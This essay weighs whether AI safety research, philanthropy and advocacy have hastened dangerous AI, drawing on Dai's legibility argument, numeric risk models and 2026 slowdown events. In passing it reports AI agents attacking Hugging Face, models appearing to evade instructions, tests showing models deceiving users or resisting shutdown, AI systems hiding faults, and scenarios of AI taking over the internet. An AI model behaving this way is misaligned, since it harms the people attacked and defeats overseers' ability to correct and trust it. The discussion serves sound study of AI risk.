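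MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to halt development. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't act aggressively and soon. Such warnings have reached officials. MIRI cites a report commissioned by the US State Department in which the firm Gladstone AI warned that loss of control could be an "extinction-level threat". Britain held an international summit on AI safety in 2023.

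Others drew the opposite lesson from the same premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, argued in a widely read series of essays in June 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to reach it before China. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

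The order of events suggests that the essays influenced the commission, but it doesn't prove it. Governments also had reasons of their own to compete. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, long before most politicians had heard of superintelligence, and it was thinking of economic growth and military strength. (Some critics suspect companies of using talk of catastrophe as marketing, a charge that comes up again with the case for policy work.)

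### What would have happened otherwise

Letters, grants and share purchases can show what these people did and sometimes why, but not when AI would have reached its present level without them.

The cases also depend on one another, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If DeepMind had not found an investor in 2010, Google could not have bought it in 2014, and Musk and Altman would have had less reason to start OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Amodei could not have left it to start Anthropic. A single introduction at a conference could therefore account for much of the later race, unless another group would have done what DeepMind did within a year or two, in which case the introduction may have changed very little beyond which companies took part.

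The surviving records are also lopsided, because they include the founders Yudkowsky inspired but not the students who read him and decided not to work on AI. Nobody knows how many such students there were, or how much they would have contributed. A better estimate of the effect on pace needs evidence from outside these founding stories, starting with how close Google and other companies were to the same results.

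## The view that safety research brings dangerous systems into use sooner

Safety researchers could hasten the arrival of dangerous AI even if they never start a company or build a stronger model. Once they fix the faults that worry a company, it may release the system sooner, with any unnoticed faults still in it.

People often take more risks when they feel safer, a pattern known as risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives two examples. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset some of the protection. In 2004 Hagel and Meeuwisse linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Seat belts still do good overall unless the extra recklessness outweighs the protection, and the same is true of AI safety research.

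### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, places safety problems on a spectrum from legible to illegible. Company leaders and officials can see and understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to deploy a system until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system anyway.

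His examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and models that say they want humanity to die out. He suggests that xAI's most legible problem is probably a model that is too "woke". *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives examples of illegible problems. People who gain enormous power from AI may be corrupted by it, and AI systems may manipulate people's values without anyone intending it. Much of human morality may be a by-product of competition for status, in which case an AI that faithfully acted on people's values could do frightening things.

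Suppose a system has both legible and illegible problems. Its developer delays deploying it because of the legible ones, which gives researchers time to work on the illegible ones. Once someone solves the legible problems, the developer deploys the system and that time runs out. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, much as work on capabilities does.

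Dai would rather people made illegible problems legible to leaders. He considers this almost as good as solving them, because leaders would then wait for a solution. But in his view, once leaders understand a problem, solving it can do harm while other problems remain hidden, so researchers who succeed in explaining one should consider moving on to the next. Dai also thinks MIRI's campaign focuses too much on the danger that misaligned AI will seize control. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, officials would see no further reason to hold AI back, though many other dangers would remain.

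Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, and the idea came to him as he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. One commenter replied that without Carlsmith's work on the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. Many problems are easy to see but don't delay deployment. Dai answers such objections by limiting the argument to problems that are likely to delay it. This makes the argument more plausible, but it then covers much less safety research.

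Another commenter distrusted any argument that an obvious improvement is bad because other people will respond badly to it. Dai pointed out that people who build stronger models could use the same defence, since their work also does harm only if someone deploys those models too early.

Paul Christiano worked with Amodei on training models on people's preferences, a method this criticism often targets. He has a different reply. As Dai restates it, researchers have to learn to align today's models, a legible problem, before they can align systems too capable for people to check, a less legible one. Dai questions how much the second task depends on the first, and asks whether still less legible problems would be safer to work on.

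Christiano's reply is a good defence of research that teaches us something about later systems, but not of work that only patches a current product. Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, but legible ones tend to be easier to make progress on because researchers can reproduce them in experiments.

Research on a legible problem can be useful even if it fails. If researchers repeatedly try and fail to stop users from getting round a model's safeguards, officials have better evidence that the problem is hard and more reason to be cautious.

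### An example with numbers

Suppose a system has two independent faults, one visible and one hidden. If the developer deploys the system as it is, the visible fault has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the hidden one has a 10 percent chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent.

Now suppose researchers cut the visible risk to 4 percent, and the developer deploys the system at once. The hidden risk is still 10 percent, and the total is 13.6 percent.

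Without that research, the developer might have waited. In time, other people would have brought the visible risk down to 4 percent and the hidden risk down to 3 percent, for a combined risk of 6.9 percent.

| What happens | Visible risk | Hidden risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research, and the developer deploys anyway | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Research, and the developer deploys at once | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
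| No research, and the developer waits | 4% | 3% | 6.9% |

The research more than halves the risk if the developer would have deployed the system anyway, and nearly doubles it if the developer would have waited. Let p be the chance that the developer would have waited. Without the research, the expected risk is

p × 6.9% + (1 − p) × 28%.

The expected risk without the research equals the 13.6 percent risk with it when p, the chance of waiting, is about 68 percent, so the research does harm only if p is higher than that. At 50 percent, the expected risk without the research would be 17.4 percent, and the research would lower it by nearly four percentage points.

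The 68 percent threshold depends on how much waiting would reduce the hidden risk. If the developer waited only briefly, so that the hidden risk fell from 10 to 9 percent, the research would do harm only if the chance of waiting was above 94 percent. A larger hidden risk can lower the threshold. If the risk started at 30 percent and a long wait would reduce it to 10, the threshold would be 37 percent. People who think most of the danger is hidden therefore have more reason to agree with Dai, even if they trust AI companies no more than his critics do.

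Persuading developers to wait also lowers the expected risk in the example. With the original numbers, the risk falls by about 2.1 points for each ten-point increase in the chance that they wait.

### Would developers wait?

Many commenters on Dai's post doubted that companies would hold back a system they could see was dangerous. One called this premise the "halt assumption" and pointed to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if their leaders could plainly see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

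The Grok case is weak evidence about catastrophes, because a company that tolerates an offensive chatbot may still refuse to release a system that could kill millions of people. Nearly all releases so far have the same limitation, since they show only that developers will deploy systems with known faults when the likely damage is modest.

The best evidence for waiting comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As Dai's argument predicts, a company that now makes most of its money from its models held them back because of problems its leaders could see.

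But the pause covers only general release, and a dangerous system can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses new models to build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Two weeks is very little time to find a fault that nobody has thought to look for, so Anthropic's wait is closer to the brief one in the example than to the long one.

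Other developers did not stop. Google and OpenAI both released stronger models that autumn, as did Anthropic before its pause. The US government has not made developers wait either. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early December, a government task force met the companies to set safety deadlines under the accord, according to *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026). Those deadlines could still hold back a model, but companies can leave the accord because it is voluntary.

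The number of developers also matters. Suppose three companies are about to finish equally dangerous systems, and each has an 80 percent chance of waiting, whatever the others do. The chance that all three wait is 51 percent. Raising it to 68 percent would require each company to have an 88 percent chance of waiting. The odds are better if the companies watch one another and wait together, and worse if each fears that the others won't wait.

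Some economic theory supports Dai's view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies advance AI while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, so safety research that lowered the risk could restart a race that fear had stopped. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar effect among businesses that use AI, which gain by deploying more of it when they have better security controls. Both models show why a sensible company might respond to better safety by taking on more risk, but neither measures how often companies do so.

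A 68 percent chance of waiting seems too high for the whole industry. It is more believable for one cautious company that has a comfortable lead and has found a fault that frightens its leaders. Researchers who fix that kind of fault have the most reason to worry about what else is wrong with the system.

### The doomed climber

Dai's argument assumes that people could solve the hidden problems if they had more time. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider what follows if AI will fail no matter what anyone does.

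They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her. Someone who cares about her should refuse to give her the chalk. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure, which the philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
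2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

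Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that any safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and machines. They add that each step closer to perfect safety is harder because it requires more precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety usually stays ahead of the danger, a single lapse is enough to cause serious harm, and the later it happens, the worse the harm will be.

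Other people accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers think the same obstacles apply here, and that harm is often harder to undo than to prevent. They make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles on the rock, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so they might be a good idea even though she would climb higher.

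These are reasons to expect a failure at some point, but not to be certain of one. The philosophers say nobody can be completely sure that AI will destroy humanity, since a superintelligent system might ignore people. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out four ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that aims to do so. If each of these has a one-in-ten chance of saving humanity when the others fail, humanity has about a 34 percent chance of surviving (1 − 0.9⁴).

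The argument can still hold if failure isn't certain, though. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill a million. A safety measure that rules out the early failure must also have a 99 percent chance of preventing the late one just to break even. So how fast the damage grows matters more than whether failure is certain.

A bigger weakness of that calculation is that it treats the early failure as the only one. The philosophers discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Similarly, a company whose AI kills 10,000 people might repair it, carry on and have a worse failure later. Withholding the safety measure would then have led to 10,000 deaths without preventing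 the later failure.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that a smaller, early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against a larger one. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could bring the final disaster forward. They accept that the overall effect is complicated. The argument for holding back safety research works only if early failures persuade people to stop developing dangerous systems.

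### Failures that serve as warnings

Warning signs lead companies and governments to put more effort into safety. This reduces failures, so people worry less and the effort falls again. The effort responds to the failures people have seen rather than to the actual danger. If AI systems learn to hide their faults, people may feel safe enough when they aren't.

A donor who pays to prevent visible failures may therefore also prevent some of what companies and governments would have done in response. The loss could be large if the failures would have led to a strict law or an international treaty.

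On this argument, the right time to prevent failures depends on how capable AI is. At first, AI systems can't take over the world even if nobody guards against it, so people can survive the systems' failures and learn from them. Later, the systems could take over without safeguards, so safeguards become essential. Eventually, no safeguard will be able to contain them, and humanity's survival will depend on whether they are aligned.

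This view suggests that researchers should develop some safeguards now but keep them private, and companies should start using them only when AI is nearly able to take over. The objection does not apply to research on how to align much more powerful systems, or on how countries could verify a treaty, because neither prevents the failures people see today.

The plan is risky because nobody knows when the first period will end, or whether it already has. Companies also need time to install safeguards and get them working, and a company that starts too late may not get another chance. The failures also harm people in the meantime.

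Less safety work now might not even produce better warnings. Small failures could lead companies to fix their systems, preventing the one large failure that would have moved governments to act. People who make the argument recognise this, and think that work to prevent warning signs is at worst slightly harmful. Researchers can also supply warnings themselves, by showing in controlled tests that a model deceives its users or resists being shut down. These tests have no victims, though they probably alarm fewer people than a real attack would.

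The events of 2026 give the argument some support. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the industry to slow down increased after the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the White House accord followed the same month. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

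But the timing doesn't show that the incidents caused these decisions, and Amodei says no incident led to Anthropic's delay. The accord is also far weaker than the treaty that would justify letting failures happen. If a serious, widely reported attack leads mainly to voluntary promises, a donor gives up little by preventing the next one. A much worse failure might lead to much stronger laws, but safety research most needs to prevent failures of that kind.

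### Careful companies and reckless rivals

Safety research can also leave the most powerful AI systems with the company least likely to handle them safely. This can happen if only careful companies adopt an expensive new safeguard and fall behind a reckless competitor as a result. The competitor's lead then tends to grow, because a better model brings in more revenue and investment and can help build the next one.

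Even a short delay from a safeguard could change which company is ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a careful company is two months ahead and the safeguard delays it by three, it ends up a month behind.

Careful companies can lose business in other ways. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to federal contractors.

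A company that falls behind may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose it. Company leaders have more to lose and more advisers than the participants did, but they may feel the same pressure.

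Even a public warning about a danger can increase the risk if it leads a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this with two companies that share the risk of an accident. Suppose one company's warning lowers the risk by two percentage points, but the rival would add five by speeding up. The warning then raises the risk on average if it has more than a 40 percent chance of making the rival speed up. The model includes only two companies and doesn't establish how large these effects really are.

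The argument about uneven adoption applies only to safeguards that cost a company more than they bring in. Even reckless companies have reason to adopt an inexpensive method that makes a product more reliable. Dai has nearly the opposite worry, that safety research makes it easier for a company to deploy its systems. The same research is therefore unlikely to cause both problems at the same company. Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper narrows the gap between careful and reckless companies, though it may also lead both to deploy sooner.

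Amodei's "race to the top" works partly through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this. He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

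Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced it was slowing down. This counts against the idea that investors always favor the most reckless company, but one morning's trading can't show whether Anthropic will keep its competitive position.

Common rules would address the problem more directly, because a safeguard that every company has to adopt gives none of them an advantage. The White House accord contains the same requests for OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia, but it isn't binding and doesn't cover Chinese developers. For this reason, people who worry about uneven adoption want donors to spend more on lobbying and policy, even if technical research gets less funding.

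## The view that money should go to policy and slowing AI

Some donors and campaigners want to move money from technical research to advocacy, regulation and ways of verifying treaties, because a law or treaty can bind reckless developers as well as careful ones.

MIRI has made that move itself. It worked mainly on technical alignment for most of its history, but came to doubt that the research would succeed in time. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty they want governments to sign, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track advanced chips and check how their owners use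 them, while people could keep using today's AI applications.

ControlAI concentrates on legislators. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, now pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists his priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres, and off-switches.

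Advocates also think policy work is neglected. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* says the institute didn't know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund its new work. American tax law also largely keeps private foundations from funding lobbying and bars charities from backing candidates. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that closed in August 2026, told applicants and donors that friction over "policy-adjacent" grants was part of the reason for closing.

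Especially few funders say they support treaty verification. Of the 13 main funders that Manifund profiles, only the GTR AI Safety Fund lists it as a subject, though others may fund it without saying so. A German investor launched that fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for the first AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision.

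Another argument is that someone has to be ready when an incident makes governments willing to act. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published a report. Amodei also gives METR as his example of the outside evaluators he wants inside every frontier developer. METR could take on these roles in 2026 because donors had funded it years earlier. But METR and Redwood are mainly technical organisations, so their example supports funding people who can act in a crisis more than it supports taking money away from technical work.

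### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They didn't ask their own employers to go first, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

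Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed first giving evaluators employee-like access to each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

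The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They did not propose stopping, and Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). China's response was also hostile, judging by the phrase "Cold War tactic" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. But MIRI has collected Chinese statements going back to 2017 that suggest more willingness to cooperate.

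People who have spent years warning about AI can reasonably claim some credit for the recent shift in opinion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* observed that such warnings had circulated for a decade without producing a reckoning this significant. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributed the shift to the Hugging Face attack, evidence that people had tried to use AI for biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of warnings and of people's own experience with AI. Amodei and Altman had both worried about superintelligence before they ran AI companies, so they were probably readier than most executives to see the attack as a sign of worse to come.

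A sceptic can point out that the warnings came first and the companies kept accelerating until something went wrong. Amodei himself thinks the pause some campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense". He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a successful campaign for an early pause would have given researchers time they could not have used well. The leaders' long-standing fear of AI also helped persuade some of them to build it, so anyone who counts that fear as a success of the warnings in 2026 must also count it against the warnings in 2015.

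Calls to slow AI have not yet slowed it much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Amodei proposes that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. That would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

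Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. People who agree that AI is moving too fast can still disagree about a pause, so a donor has to choose between campaigns with quite different aims.

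### Secrecy and concentrated power

Matthew Petti argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in September 2026 that fear of superintelligence is making AI less safe. In his view, would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, want to leave the technology to "an unaccountable monopoly". If governments banned uncontrolled research, he argues, the public would know less about what AI can do and would lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known people in AI safety. In the hopeful one, the US government forces all AI companies to consolidate under presidential control.

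Events in 2026 give Petti some support. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The Trump administration responded by taking on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself and discusses it mainly with officials still has the model, while everyone else knows less about it.

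But many people who fear superintelligence also fear concentrated power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a January essay, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Several rules that safety advocates support would also make companies less secretive. California makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would report incidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

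A halt like MIRI's would apply to the largest companies too, so none of them would own a superintelligence. But it would give governments the power to track chips and outlaw some research. Petti's charge is most convincing against schemes that license a few trusted companies to continue while everyone else must stop. It is much weaker against rules on disclosure and outside inspection, which donors can support without supporting licensing schemes.

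### Marketing and regulatory capture

The September calls also revived the suspicion that companies warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Strict rules could also keep out smaller competitors, which would be a form of regulatory capture, where an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement".

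In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long written about AI risk, calls these stories clearly false. He starts with people who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, both warn of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Others left AI companies to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

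Alexander also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger at length with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Alexander adds that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot. Market evidence partly supports this. AI shares fell in the week of the September calls, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own pause in November.

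This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still help pass a law that favours incumbents. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe* that advocates of regulation had given little thought to how regulatory capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely.

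How much a rule helps incumbents depends on what it requires. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier estimate by Alexander that safety regulation adds at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. A cost that small would not keep many competitors out, and California reserves its heaviest duties for large companies. But a general slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking of developers, which may be one reason why Meta, a huge company that trails the leaders, opposes a slowdown.

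### Attention to present harms

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing bias. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show whether the discussion draws attention away from other problems.

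Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

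The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Participants in every group of the third experiment still considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

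In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The third, larger experiment found no such effect.

So reading a few alarming headlines probably doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, and the experiments didn't measure how either is divided among these issues. They also didn't measure the effects of years of such coverage. Critics who worry mainly about lawmakers' attention could still be right.

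### Counter-spending

Advocacy can also provoke opponents who have more money. In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposed the kind of state AI laws that safety groups had promoted. Two former members of Congress responded by starting Public First to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's advocacy arm.

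Suppose the chance that a safety bill passes equals its supporters' share of all campaign spending. If they spend $20 million and their opponents spend $100 million, the bill has a one-in-six chance. If the supporters double their spending and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 29 percent. To bring it back to one in six, the opponents would have to double their spending as well, adding $100 million. The extra advocacy backfires only if the opponents add more than five dollars for each extra dollar the supporters spend. That could happen if a small campaign draws the attention of an industry that had been ignoring the issue, but it is less likely once both sides are fighting.

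Money only partly decides elections. The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and that pro-safety groups did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result shows that well-funded opponents can lose, but it is poor evidence that spending by safety groups caused their defeat.

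### Stored computing power

Some people who would welcome slower progress worry that AI could advance faster than before once a pause ends. If companies keep buying chips while a ban stops them from training stronger models, they will have far more computing power when the ban ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this stored potential an overhang, and asks whether a company that resumes large training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

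In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and uses them as a scenario. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a company that stops for a year can do research twice as fast when it resumes.

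If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, it then needs only about 11 months for the remaining work instead of 18, so it finishes about five months late. Yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. In the model, a system adds some risk every month it is in use, and more capable systems add more. Waiting with a relatively weak system therefore adds little risk, and the faster progress afterwards shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of capability just before the end.

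A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous system, and in the model a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The model also assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly the company gets there. Anyone who worries about an overhang is likely to reject that assumption, because people in a hurry make more mistakes. What companies do during the pause may matter more. If they devote the idle computing power to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on Gan's assumptions about how safety research works.

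Governments could avoid much of the overhang by limiting computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half of the time, which had been doubling every seven months. Its model implies that if computing power grew half as fast, each doubling would take 14 months. Even the slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending forecasts would delay AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. But the model doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development, which Amodei says has now begun, so both dates are probably too late.

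Growing computing power also makes a treaty harder to keep. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind the leader when a mutual pause starts would need 12 months to catch up secretly. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, which leaves the other country little time to notice and respond. Both countries must therefore spend more on monitoring as the pause goes on, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months.

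If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. The exact figures depend on values Gan chose for illustration. Still, 32 months is well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for a treaty, so a pause that long would need even cheaper monitoring, or a limit on the growth of computing power as well.

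## Would AI have advanced as fast without safety-minded people?

Whether people who worry about AI have sped it up depends on what would have happened if they had never founded, funded or joined the companies that build it. Another group might have done the same work slightly later, leaving AI a few months behind where it is now. The work might have gone ahead on much the same schedule under less careful leaders. Or nobody might have done it for years.

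The answer can differ by company. It is easier to believe that AI would have been delayed by years without safety-minded people at DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously, than at Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already training large language models.

### Signs that someone else would have done it

The growth of computing power suggests that AI would have been delayed only briefly without safety-minded people. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Their result, which owed nothing to warnings about superintelligence, set off much of the later investment in AI. Chips kept improving for commercial reasons, so each year more groups could afford to repeat what the leaders had done. But cheap chips only make a result possible. When Amodei wanted 10,000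 of them for GPT-3, hardly anyone else was working on that scale, and a company that doubted the approach could have ignored it for some time.

Near-simultaneous discoveries are also a sign that people are replaceable. If two groups reach the same result a few months apart, removing one of them costs only those months. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in 2017. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't open it to the general public. It then released its own chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT. So the technology would probably have existed without OpenAI, but Google might have held it back for longer. That is awkward for anyone who thinks safety-minded founders took the place of more reckless ones. (LaMDA came after GPT-3, so it wasn't a fully independent discovery.)

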